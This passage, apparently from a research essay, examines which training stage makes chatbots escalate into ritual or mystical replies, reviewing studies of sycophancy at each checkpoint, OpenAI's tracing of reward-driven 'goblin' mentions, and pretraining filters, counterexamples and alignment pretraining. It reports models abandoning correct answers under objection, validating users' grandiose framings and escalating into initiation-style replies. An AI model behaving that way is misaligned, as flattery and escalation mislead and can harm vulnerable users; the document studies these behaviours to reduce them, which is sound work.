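Training a frontier model 51 times to explain a few ritual-themed outputs is impractical, so the result has to come from smaller models. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested how well this works in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained models of several sizes on each of ten datasets and checked whether the datasets that gave a low loss in small models also gave a low loss in models with 760 million parameters. The losses of models with 57 million parameters, which used 175 times less compute, generally predicted those of the larger models well. With 370 times less compute, the correlation was still high on four of six test sets but weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test question answering.

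Small models were informative even on tasks where their accuracy was no better than guessing. This is encouraging because a model with 57 million parameters can't hold a conversation or escalate one. The researcher can still compute $D$, the effect of the cue word on the probabilities of a mystical and a plain reply, and check whether removing the lore reduces it.

There are good reasons not to extrapolate too far. The ten datasets differed much more than a corpus with lore differs from one without it, and large differences are easier to predict. A frontier model probably takes at least a million times as much compute to train as the largest model in the study, a far bigger gap than a factor of 175. What a model learns from a document also changes with the model's size, as the Minecraft example from Grosse and colleagues suggests.

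Small runs also include very little of the relevant text. If the full corpus has 10,000 documents about Warhammer's Molech, as supposed earlier, a proportional sample of 20 billion tokens would include about 43 of them. The researcher could give all eight clusters more weight in the small runs, but then she would be studying a corpus that no developer uses.

A sensible compromise is to run the full design on small models and repeat only the most important removals, including at least one pair, at two or three larger sizes. If the lore matters more than the occult manuals at 150 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, it is reasonable to expect the same in a somewhat larger model trained on similar data. The small runs can't show which cluster matters for ChatGPT if the order changes between 1 billion and 7 billion.

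## What pretraining supplies and what later training adds

The 51-run design removes text from the pretraining corpus, so it would waste compute if the behaviour comes from a later stage. Grandiose escalation has at least three components, which different stages could supply: the vocabulary and genre of ritual, a tendency to follow the user's lead, and a tendency to go one step further instead of checking what the user meant. A model with only the first would write a rite for Molech if asked, but would otherwise keep discussing Leviticus.

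Nobody seems to have measured mystical replies at each stage of a model's training. The evidence in this section instead concerns sycophancy, clarifying questions, a tendency to mention goblins, and four character traits.

### Characters form early

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) follows persona vectors, the activation directions that correspond to character traits, through 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B saved during pretraining. It covers four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. Because a base model doesn't reliably follow an instruction to play a role, the researchers described a character called Alex who had the trait or its opposite, and let the model continue a text about what Alex would do. A judge model discarded continuations that were incoherent or did not show the intended character.

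Usable directions appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. Steering towards evil reached full strength at about that point, but steering towards humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The earliest directions were rough, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the final ones, but they could still steer the fully post-trained model. Apertus-8B, another open model, showed a similar pattern, although directions for evil taken before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on its chat version.

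Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed. Steering can't fully establish this. It shows that the chat model still responds when its activations are pushed along the direction from outside, but the model might never move that way on its own. How strongly a persona is expressed also matters a great deal to users. In OLMo-3, DPO weakened steering towards evil and sycophancy more than any other stage did. Post-training can also change a model's general outlook. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that the post-trained Llama 3.1 70B rated the world as less good, safe and alive than its base model did.

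None of the four traits is mystical, and a tendency to initiate people might form later than evil does. If it forms just as early, at 0.22% of pretraining, the model would have seen only about 22 of the 10,000 documents on Warhammer's Molech in the earlier example. The general character of a priest would then have to come from much more common text, and the game could supply little more than names. Influence functions would probably miss this early learning because they describe the end of training. Small retraining runs would look more useful because they cover 20 billion tokens, more than the 13 billion the model would have seen by that point, though a smaller model might need more text to learn the same character.

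### Agreement at each stage

Researchers usually blame preference training for sycophancy, because raters often favour answers that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked this on three open model families: SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B, and Tülu 3 8B, which starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. They tested each one after every major stage with three benchmarks:

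- SycEval asks a mathematical or medical question and then disputes the answer. The score is the share of disputes that turn a correct answer into a wrong one.
- An older set of questions from Anthropic has users describe themselves and their opinions before asking the model to take a side. A model that ignored the user would agree about 50% of the time.
- ELEPHANT scores mostly personal advice, for instance on whether the reply validates the user's feelings and whether it accepts the user's framing of the problem.

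| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
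| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint reached at least 92% of the preference-trained model's score. Preference training raised the score in only four of them, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

The 92% figure slightly overstates SFT's contribution because it is measured from zero. On the opinion questions, where 50% is neutral, OLMo 3 was 29.6 points above neutral after SFT and 43.5 points above it at the end of training, so SFT had reached only 68% of the final excess. Most of the later increase came from the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check. This is still consistent with the paper's title, since that stage involves no human preferences.

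ELEPHANT's average also obscures a difference between accepting a user's framing and validating their emotions, which matters for escalation. Among coherent replies to open-ended requests for advice, the base models already accepted the user's framing 91–94% of the time, compared with 63% for replies written by people. Emotional validation rose from 37–47% in the base models to 65–84% after SFT. The base figures are less certain because more than half of the base models' replies were incoherent. If the same pattern holds for grandiose claims, the readiness to build on "I have been chosen" comes from pretraining, and SFT increases the emotional validation.

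Yang and colleagues then looked for the training data responsible. They extracted a sycophancy direction from 450 pairs of answers to the opinion questions, where the answers in each pair differed only in the letter of the chosen option, and measured how far each dataset's text projected onto it. Per example, SFT and preference data scored about the same in SmolLM3, preference data scored higher in OLMo 3, and SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3. But SFT exposed the models to 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training did, and in every family the four highest-scoring datasets were SFT datasets.

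They say that these projections are not causal proof, and the rankings are good reason for caution. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consists of school mathematics problems, including one about a farmer called Mr. Johnson who wants to weigh his cows, and SmolLM3's consists of summaries. For Tülu 3, the dataset rankings from the base and final models were only weakly correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.18. In OLMo 3, steering with the direction at the layer used for scoring raised judged sycophancy by less than one point out of 100. The direction may partly measure a cheerful tone or the presence of named people. The number of examples is also a poor measure of influence, because preference training uses the difference between two answers, and the preferred answers scored higher than the rejected ones in all three model families.

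### Deferring to a claim and giving in to an objection

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that the word "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. They tested 13 checkpoints from five lineages of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. In one test, a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question, and in the other, the user objected after the model answered.

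They separated how far a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. If the model prefers answer $a$ and the claim names answer $b$, its lead without the claim is

$$\text{gap}_0 = \log \frac{p(a)}{p(b)}$$

The push is the amount by which the claim reduces this lead, and the answer can flip to $b$ only if the push is at least as large as the lead. In an invented example, a base model has a lead of 1 and a claim pushes it by 1.5, so its answer flips. Its post-trained descendant has a lead of 4 and the same claim pushes it by 3, so it keeps its answer. Counting only flips would make the post-trained model seem less sycophantic, even though the claim reduced its lead by twice as much.

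Post-training made the lead 2 to 20 times as large, depending on the model and the questions. But the base models' answers already shifted toward claims, and shifted more for some sources than others. A professor's statement usually moved them more than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues compared base and released models on ten such orderings across the lineages and four datasets, and the direction matched in 196 of 200 cases.

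Merely mentioning an option also made it more likely. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had between half and all of the effect of a professor endorsing B. This is the closest thing in these studies to a cue-word effect, and it was present before any post-training.

In conversation, by contrast, the three base models that Yao and colleagues could measure mostly kept their correct answers when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every post-trained checkpoint gave up correct answers more often than its base did, at every level of firmness in the user's challenge. The behaviour was present after SFT, which produced the highest rate in Tülu 3 before DPO lowered it, while in OLMo 2 the rate grew at each stage. The effect was stronger when the user named an alternative answer. Post-trained models switched to it on 61–100% of the questions they had answered correctly,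 compared with 12–52% when the same claim came before the question. One base model, Llama 3.1, also switched on about half.

This result is reasonably compatible with SycEval, even though base models there abandoned correct answers in 59–78% of disputes. SycEval's disputes always name another answer, often with invented evidence, and half of them come before the question. Its prompt for base models also ends with "Revised Answer:", which strongly encourages a change. SycEval therefore mixes deference to a claim with giving in to an objection. The opinion questions and ELEPHANT's framing score mostly measure deference, and the base models scored high on both. Pretraining teaches a model to treat statements in the prompt as evidence, and post-training, often as early as SFT, teaches an assistant to yield and to validate.

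*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a less compatible conclusion, attributing susceptibility to misleading hints largely to alignment tuning. Gupta and colleagues put such hints into multiple-choice prompts for five model families, and four of the base models flipped on only 0.2–4% as many questions as their chat versions. However, these are counts of flips, and a model can flip only on a question it first answered correctly, so some of the gap may just reflect fewer correct answers from the base models in this format. Gupta and colleagues also found weak traces of the hints in most of the base models' activations, and the clearest trace was for an explicit suggestion by the user.

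The Qwen2.5 base model was the exception, flipping even more often than its chat version. Its developers had used earlier chat models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. Gupta and colleagues couldn't test whether this caused the difference, but a behavior from post-training could plausibly enter a later model's pretraining this way.

### When the preference data contains no example of the behaviour

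The strongest causal evidence, which comes from retraining, shows that preference training can matter a lot. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 3 7B 1,000 factual questions that it answered correctly, then challenged each answer with messages such as "Are you sure?". The model changed to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO.

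Half of the DPO data came from a simple recipe in which the large model Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The reward that best explains such labels is

$$r(y) = \ln \frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the preferred and the rejected model give to the answer $y$. This reward favours whatever the preferred model does more often, which includes giving in: Qwen3-32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Training on this half alone produced a rate of 35%. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers became the preferred ones, the rate fell to 0.6%. The prompts and answers were identical, so the labels must have caused the difference. Across 15 models trained with different pairs of teachers, the log-ratio of the teachers' rates explained about three-quarters of the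 variation in the student's rate.

Yang and colleagues had tested the same OLMo 3 checkpoints and found that DPO added only 3.3 points on SycEval. The type of challenge probably explains most of the discrepancy. SycEval's challenges give a different answer and often reasons for it, and they already overturned 60% of OLMo 3's correct answers after SFT. Blank and colleagues' challenges give neither, which leaves more room for DPO to have a visible effect. In Blank and colleagues' test, the official Tülu 3 became slightly less sycophantic after DPO. DPO also made it give in less often on SycEval and in Yao and colleagues' test of a bare objection. When DPO instead used answers from the two Qwen models, the sycophancy rate more than doubled from its SFT level. The data used in a training stage therefore explains much more than which stage it is.

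This case suggests that reading documents may not reveal the source of a behaviour. Only 11 of about 260,000 preference pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the assistant wrongly giving in. Blank and colleagues also ranked the pairs with an attribution method that compares activations, much like the projection difference. Filtering out 30,000 pairs with this method had earlier reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%, but filtering out 60,000 here didn't reduce sycophancy. The signal was spread across so many examples that no small group accounted for it.

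If escalation spreads in the same way, a developer could create it even if the post-training data contained no rituals. The model that wrote the preferred answers would only need to play along with esoteric claims more often than the model that wrote the rejected ones. This extrapolates from multiple-choice questions, but it is easy to test by measuring both models' escalation rates.

### Going further instead of asking

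A person who hears "Tell me about Molech and the gate" might ask whether the speaker means the god or the game. That question would stop many escalations at the first turn. Clarifying questions are one form of what linguists call grounding, which means making sure that both sides understand each other.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) reports that, in versions of the open model Mistral, SFT had no detectable effect on how well the model's use of such moves matched people's. The match got worse as DPO continued, with an average correlation of −0.79 between training steps and agreement with people. The likely reason is that questions appeared in only 13.77% of preferred examples in the preference data, compared with 18.35% of rejected ones. Training on these pairs tends to favor guessing what the user meant over asking.

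The difference in the data is modest, and the models are old. The study also doesn't cover what a model does after it guesses. A wrong guess could lead to an encyclopedia entry about a war game as easily as to an initiation. Still, the results suggest that preference training is more likely than pretraining to be the reason models guess instead of asking.

There is less evidence on the habit of proposing a next step, such as ChatGPT's offer of another PDF. Ko and Geiping found that each model's conversations with itself reached the same characteristic region when they replaced the debate roles with a neutral one and when they repeated some debates with other random seeds, so the drift looks like a stable property of each model. But they compared only finished models, so their results don't show which stage of training produces it.

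### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI successfully traced one fantasy-themed habit in its models. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why they began to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increase was even more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found a pattern in who was seeing them.

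ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", whose hidden instructions called for a playful mentor who acknowledges and enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions alone could have explained this, so OpenAI examined the reinforcement learning. It compared outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. During training, use of the words rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, even though OpenAI had applied the reward only when those instructions were present.

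Reusing model outputs as training data could then spread the habit. If a rewarded style produces more goblins and some of those outputs become examples for supervised fine-tuning, the next model learns to write about goblins from the start. OpenAI found many such examples in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Mentions of frogs were mostly legitimate. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. It had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company instructed its coding tool never to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

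The evidence is incomplete. OpenAI doesn't report training the same model again without the Nerdy reward, and the 76.2% figure gives the share of datasets that favoured creatures but not the strength of the preference. Creature mentions with and without the instructions might also have risen together for some other reason. Still, the concentration in one personality, the paired comparison of rewards and the examples in the fine-tuning data all support the same account, and it would be surprising if the reward had played no part.

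A search of a pretraining corpus for "goblin" would have found fairy tales, fantasy novels and game manuals, and the model quite likely learned the word from them. But the search would not have explained why the word became almost three times as common after one launch. WIRED's account of the Molech replies could also leave out a cause, if some reward for vivid or immersive answers led ChatGPT to mention the Devourer.

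The goblins were also easy to trace, because OpenAI could count a single word, compare personalities and inspect its own rewards. Tracing an escalation that uses different words each time would require a judge model instead of a word count, and outsiders can't inspect ChatGPT's rewards.

### Compare the checkpoints first

Before attributing outputs to any cluster, a researcher should run the same cue words through every checkpoint of an open model. OLMo 3 is a good choice because its developers released the base model and the versions after SFT, DPO and the final reinforcement learning.

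She can measure each ingredient separately. $D$, the effect of a cue word on the odds of a mystical reply, shows whether the base model already links the word to the register. To measure how readily the model follows the user, she can use conversations in which the user makes an esoteric claim. To measure escalation that the user doesn't drive, she can use conversations in which the user's replies are bland and scripted. She can also count how often the model asks what the user meant.

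$D$ needs a control, because it is a difference of log-odds and post-training makes a model's preferences sharper in general. If all log-odds triple, $D$ triples too, even though the cue word has no new association. The researcher can compute the same quantity for ambiguous words with no esoteric sense, such as "python", using one reply about programming and one about snakes. An invented result might look like this:

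| Checkpoint | $D$ for cue words | Same measure for control words | Escalates with bland replies | Asks what the user meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2% | 3% |
| After SFT | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3% | 12% |
| After DPO | 4.4 | 4.5 | 14% | 5% |
| Final | 4.5 | 4.6 | 15% | 5% |

Here the cue effect triples, but so does the effect of the control words, so the association probably comes from pretraining and later stages only strengthen it. Escalation jumps at DPO, the same stage where the questions disappear. The sensible next experiment would be to repeat DPO with the labels swapped, as Blank and colleagues did, and leave the Warhammer novels alone for now. If the base model already escalated in 14% of conversations, removing clusters from the pretraining data would be much more promising.

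Base models are awkward to test in conversation. Yang and colleagues had to discard more than half of the models' replies to most kinds of prompt, and the choice of format can change the result. Researchers should therefore try both a plain transcript and the chat format, and report how many replies they kept.

A jump at SFT is also ambiguous, because SFT might have taught the model to escalate or only given it a role in which an existing tendency could show. To tell these apart, she can fine-tune the base model on a small set of dry, factual answers written by people. If that version also escalates, the tendency was probably there before SFT.

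Even a clear jump shows only when the behaviour appeared in one model's training. Other models write much of the data for SFT, and they have usually had preference training themselves. A comparison of GPT-5.5's checkpoints might have shown that the goblins first appeared in that model at SFT, but the habit seems to have started with a reward used on its predecessors. When a behaviour first appears at SFT, the researcher should find out which model wrote the examples and test that model too.

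The comparison takes little compute. With 300 conversations for the cue word and 300 for the neutral one, four checkpoints need 2,400 conversations, which a 7-billion-parameter model can generate in a matter of GPU-hours. The smallest retraining design needs more than 4,000 GPU-hours. The result can also narrow the search. If escalation in OLMo 3 starts at DPO, the researcher can examine about 260,000 preference pairs instead of 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text.

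## Filtering the pretraining data

If a base model already answers questions about old gods with rites, its developer may want to change its pretraining data. Developers' current filters mostly target other kinds of text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data and "not safe for work" content from the language model's pretraining corpus, and leaving filters tailored to individual harms for later. These steps probably wouldn't remove a ritual manual.

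### From deleting documents to adding counterexamples

Deleting documents is the most severe option. Lowering their weight and masking some of their tokens are milder, but all three amount to choosing a weight $w_t(z)$ for each token $t$ of each document $z$ in the pretraining loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_z \sum_t w_t(z)\, \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Ordinary pretraining gives every token a weight of 1 in the loss. Deleting a document sets its tokens' weights to 0, and the developer usually replaces it with other text.

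*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi et al., 2023) compares deletion with several milder methods. One is reward-weighted regression, which gives each sentence the weight $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is a classifier's score for the sentence and $\beta$ controls how strongly the score affects the weight. If $R$ runs from 0 for plain text to −1 for ritual text, $\beta = 0.5$ gives the most ritual sentences a weight of about 0.14, so the model still learns from them, but slowly.

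Masking sets the loss weight to 0 for chosen tokens only. In a fantasy novel with one initiation scene, the developer could mask the high priest's speech and train on the rest of the book. The masked words are still part of the model's input when it predicts what follows them, so it may learn something about them. Replacing them with a placeholder prevents this but leaves gaps in the story.

Labeling the training text lets a model learn a register without using it by default. In conditional training, a classifier scores every sentence, and the developer puts a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model trains on all the text and learns what usually follows each marker. When people use the model, the software starts each reply with the "good" marker. To limit escalation, the markers could be "plain" and "ceremonial", and a novelist who asked for a rite could still get one.

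Korbak and colleagues tested these methods on models with 124 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Conditional training reduced the average toxicity score of the models' text from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and left their performance on other tasks about the same. It offered the best compromise between behaviour and ability. Introducing the markers only in fine-tuning was much less effective. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) mentions later work that got good results on toxicity by marking only a fraction of the data.

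The mildest option is to add counterexamples without deleting anything. To counter escalation, these might be essays on how cults flatter new recruits, or dialogues in which an assistant asks whether the user means a god or the game of the same name.

### Removing a subject

Deleting documents works well for keeping a model ignorant of a narrow subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to remove biology that could help someone build a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Their stronger filter deleted every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did no better than random guessing on a test of the subject that scored each possible answer separately, and they showed no apparent loss on general benchmarks.

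The filtered models also substantially resisted relearning the missing material during 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of that kind of text. This was over ten times as much as earlier post-training safeguards had withstood. However, the filtered models could still answer a question when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Likewise, a chatbot that had never seen Warhammer lore could pick up the Devourer from a user's message or a web search.

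Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens did less damage to the models' knowledge of biology than filtering documents. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as the model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 to match the model trained with document filtering. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

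On medical exam questions, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly lowered their performance in biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. Restoring the medical knowledge by fine-tuning took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after a leading unlearning method.

### Removing a behaviour

The results are much less encouraging when the aim is to change how a model behaves. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web documents for harmfulness and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections of them. They then gave every model safety training and fine-tuned it on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards.

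| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Everything | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| Safest documents and rephrased harmful ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Training on only the safest documents made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text hasn't learned how to respond to it. The rephrased documents were harmful pages that a language model had rewritten to explain their risks. The moral education data consisted of articles about why certain requests are harmful.

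They also tested labels by scattering a warning marker through harmful documents. During generation, the software dropped the continuations that were most likely to lead to the marker, according to the model's probabilities. Together with the other additions, this reduced compliance to about 8%. When the marker appeared only in fine-tuning, compliance was about 30%.

The timing of these additions also matters. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used similar additions with models of the same size and 600 billion tokens. Under ordinary sampling, the base model that saw only safe text was the least safe. The safest models started with safe text and received the additions after 20% or 60% of pretraining. When the software used the warning marker to choose continuations, introducing the additions from the beginning worked better.

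Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue for keeping some bad data. They trained 1-billion-parameter OLMo models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The table compares the models' toxicity scores, out of 100, on prompts about 13 demographic groups.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
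|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| SFT | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering against toxicity | 36.30 | 16.25 |

The 4chan text made the base model more toxic but also gave it a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made toxicity easier to suppress. The benefit was small for SFT and large for DPO and steering. With steering, toxicity rose again when more than 10% of the data came from 4chan. Under weak steering, both models had nearly the same loss on ordinary text (2.63 and 2.65).

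Deletion did improve behaviour in *Alignment Pretraining*. Its blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, covering both general discussion of AI and negative depictions of non-human minds, such as the computer Hal. The 6.9-billion-parameter models answered questions about what an AI would do in a given situation, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. For some of the questions, the researchers also generated thousands of synthetic documents about similar situations. They held out the other questions to test whether the effect would generalise.

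| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Without discussion of AI | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus about 1% on misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus about 1% on aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than deleting bad ones, and the advantage remained after SFT and DPO. When the researchers used a system prompt to request good behaviour, the model trained with the good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Average performance on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 48% with filtering and to 45% with the good examples. These differences are hard to interpret because the researchers did only one training run per condition.

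*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) found a similar advantage for adding text. The researchers inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the documents, written in the voice of an assistant that judges the text against a list of values. For comparison, they trained a filtered model by excluding all harmful documents, 5.5% of the tokens, from the loss. At 3 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, the models trained on comments resisted attempts to extract harmful answers better than the filtered model. Adding comments only near the end of pretraining was enough to produce this advantage, but not to change how the models ranked values in moral dilemmas. The gains shrank when post-training did not use the same voice as the comments.

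Later fine-tuning can also erode the behavioural gains from filtering. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, found that fine-tuning on only safe images made every model produce unsafe images more often, including those pretrained on filtered data. Image generators are only distantly comparable to chatbots, but the pattern is similar to how fine-tuning on mathematics weakened the safety training of Maini and colleagues' models.

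### What carries over to ritual language

O'Brien and colleagues speculate that these results are mixed because filtering suits precise knowledge that comes from a small set of documents, but not propensities such as toxicity or a willingness to comply. Their explanation fits most of the evidence.

Grandiose escalation involves both precise knowledge and a propensity. The detail that Molech is a planet with a hidden gate is precise knowledge, and most of the text about it is on a limited number of recognisable websites, so a filter could probably remove it. Turning a question into an invitation is a propensity, and the language it uses also appears in scripture, fantasy, games, self-help and marketing. For example, "You have been chosen" occurs in sermons, the opening scenes of video games and credit card mailings.

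Deleting occult lore from the pretraining data would therefore probably not stop the model from inviting users to be initiated. Yang and colleagues found that base models readily accept a user's framing, and filtering by a list of occult words would not change that either.

Filtering may work better against conversations like those alleged in the Gavalas lawsuit. *Alignment Pretraining* filtered out stories and commentary about AI, and the model's predictions of what an AI would do improved. Stories in which a captive AI recruits one human ally are the same kind of text and are fairly easy to recognise. However, the model made those predictions by choosing between two options, which is very different from holding a two-month conversation, so the filter's effect on such conversations needs to be tested separately.

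The case for keeping bad data may not fully apply here either. In Li and colleagues' design, nearly all of the 4chan text is toxic and nearly all of the clean text is not, which makes toxicity an easy concept to separate. Ceremonial address is appropriate in a hymn but alarming in a reply to a lonely user, so a model would need examples of both, with enough context to tell them apart.

### One target in a thousand documents

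A developer who wants to delete ritual text must first find it. Suppose a corpus has one billion documents and 0.1% of them are targets, such as manuals that address the reader as an initiate. Suppose also that a classifier catches 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 2% of the other documents.

| | Documents | Deleted | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 1,000,000 | 950,000 | 50,000 |
| Others | 999,000,000 | 19,980,000 | 979,020,000 |

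Only 4.5% of the deletions are correct. In general, if targets make up a share $b$ of the corpus, and the classifier catches a share $r$ of them and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the share of correct deletions is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

For half of the deletions to be correct, $f$ would have to fall from 2% to about 0.095%, which would be hard to achieve for a category that people would struggle to define.

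Which documents the filter wrongly deletes matters more than how much text it deletes. It removes about 2% of the corpus, and O'Brien and colleagues removed four times that share without visible harm. But suppose 30 million of the non-target documents are religious writing, fantasy or self-help. If the classifier wrongly flags half of those and only 0.5% of the rest, its overall error rate is still 2%. A developer who looked only at that rate would not notice the loss of half the documents in these three genres.

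A second classifier can help, because it only has to process the 21 million flagged documents. If it has the same error rates as the first and its mistakes are independent, it confirms 902,500 targets and about 400,000 other documents, which raises precision to 69%. But both classifiers would probably misclassify the same novels and hymns. If the second wrongly confirms 30% of the first's false positives, precision is only 13%. O'Brien and colleagues used a second stage on the data for the last part of pretraining, where it reduced the share of deleted documents from 9.36% to 4.96%.

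The developer also has to decide what to do about the 50,000 targets that the filter missed. Rathi and Radford found that even small increases in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate with a stricter threshold and a larger model, but a stricter threshold deletes even more non-target text.

Labeling documents instead of removing them makes these errors less damaging, because the model still learns from the 20 million documents wrongly marked "ceremonial". The marker would be nearly meaningless, since 95% of the documents that carry it are not targets. But only about 0.005% of the unmarked documents are targets, a twentieth of the original share, so starting every reply with the "plain" marker could work quite well even with a poor classifier. The model would also learn to avoid the style of the wrongly marked hymns and novels in its ordinary replies, but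 this is a much smaller loss than removing them from training.

### What the deleted text would have taught

None of these experiments measured what filtering does to religious or literary knowledge. Sam and colleagues' results suggest that filtering can substantially reduce general knowledge. Their model trained only on safe text correctly answered 6.0% of the questions in a trivia test, compared with 12.7% for a model also trained on rephrased harmful documents from the start. The extra synthetic text may explain some of the difference. MMLU, which O'Brien and colleagues used to measure general knowledge, has a section on world religions. A developer who filters ritual text should at least report the score for that section separately.

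Many requests about religion to ChatGPT are presumably about prayers, rites or scripture that a filter for ceremonial language would catch. A filter trained to find direct address and promises of transformation would probably mistakenly delete more Pagan and charismatic Christian writing than academic theology. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment methods, points out that classifiers can remove abstract viewpoints as well as facts, and that altered public data can influence other developers' models without their knowledge. If one company released a filtered corpus, everyone who trained on it would inherit its gaps.

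Filtering could also make the model worse at helping users in distress, which is a more serious loss. When Michael Lines told GPT-4o he believed he was the son of man, a good reply depended on recognising that this might be a symptom of mania. A model can learn to do this from memoirs of psychosis, accounts by people who have left cults and clinical case reports, but the filter may remove these texts because they quote the kind of language it screens for.

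Rathi and Radford's filtered models illustrate the risk. They could tell medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model learns to separate familiar from unfamiliar text, which is enough for refusing a whole subject. After refusal training, the model with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many ordinary requests. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

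The model would handle religion poorly if it refused everything unfamiliar. It has to distinguish a believer from a novelist, and both from someone who has stopped sleeping and thinks a prophecy is about them.

The developer has to weigh these losses against the benefit of the model never learning the habit. That benefit is large and durable when the target is knowledge, but the evidence is much weaker for behaviour, and deletion sometimes backfired. Deletion seems justified only for a small, well-defined cluster that retraining has already shown to matter. Labels and counterexamples are more promising for the rest, because mistakes do less harm and the model keeps the knowledge it needs to recognise trouble.

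Counterexamples are also easier to try. In *Alignment Pretraining*, training on a further billion tokens at the end, half of them from synthetic documents about aligned AIs, gave most of the benefit of using such documents throughout. After post-training, this model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on them throughout. A developer could test dialogues about ambiguous gods in the same way, without repeating the main pretraining run.

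### Chatbot text that returns to the web

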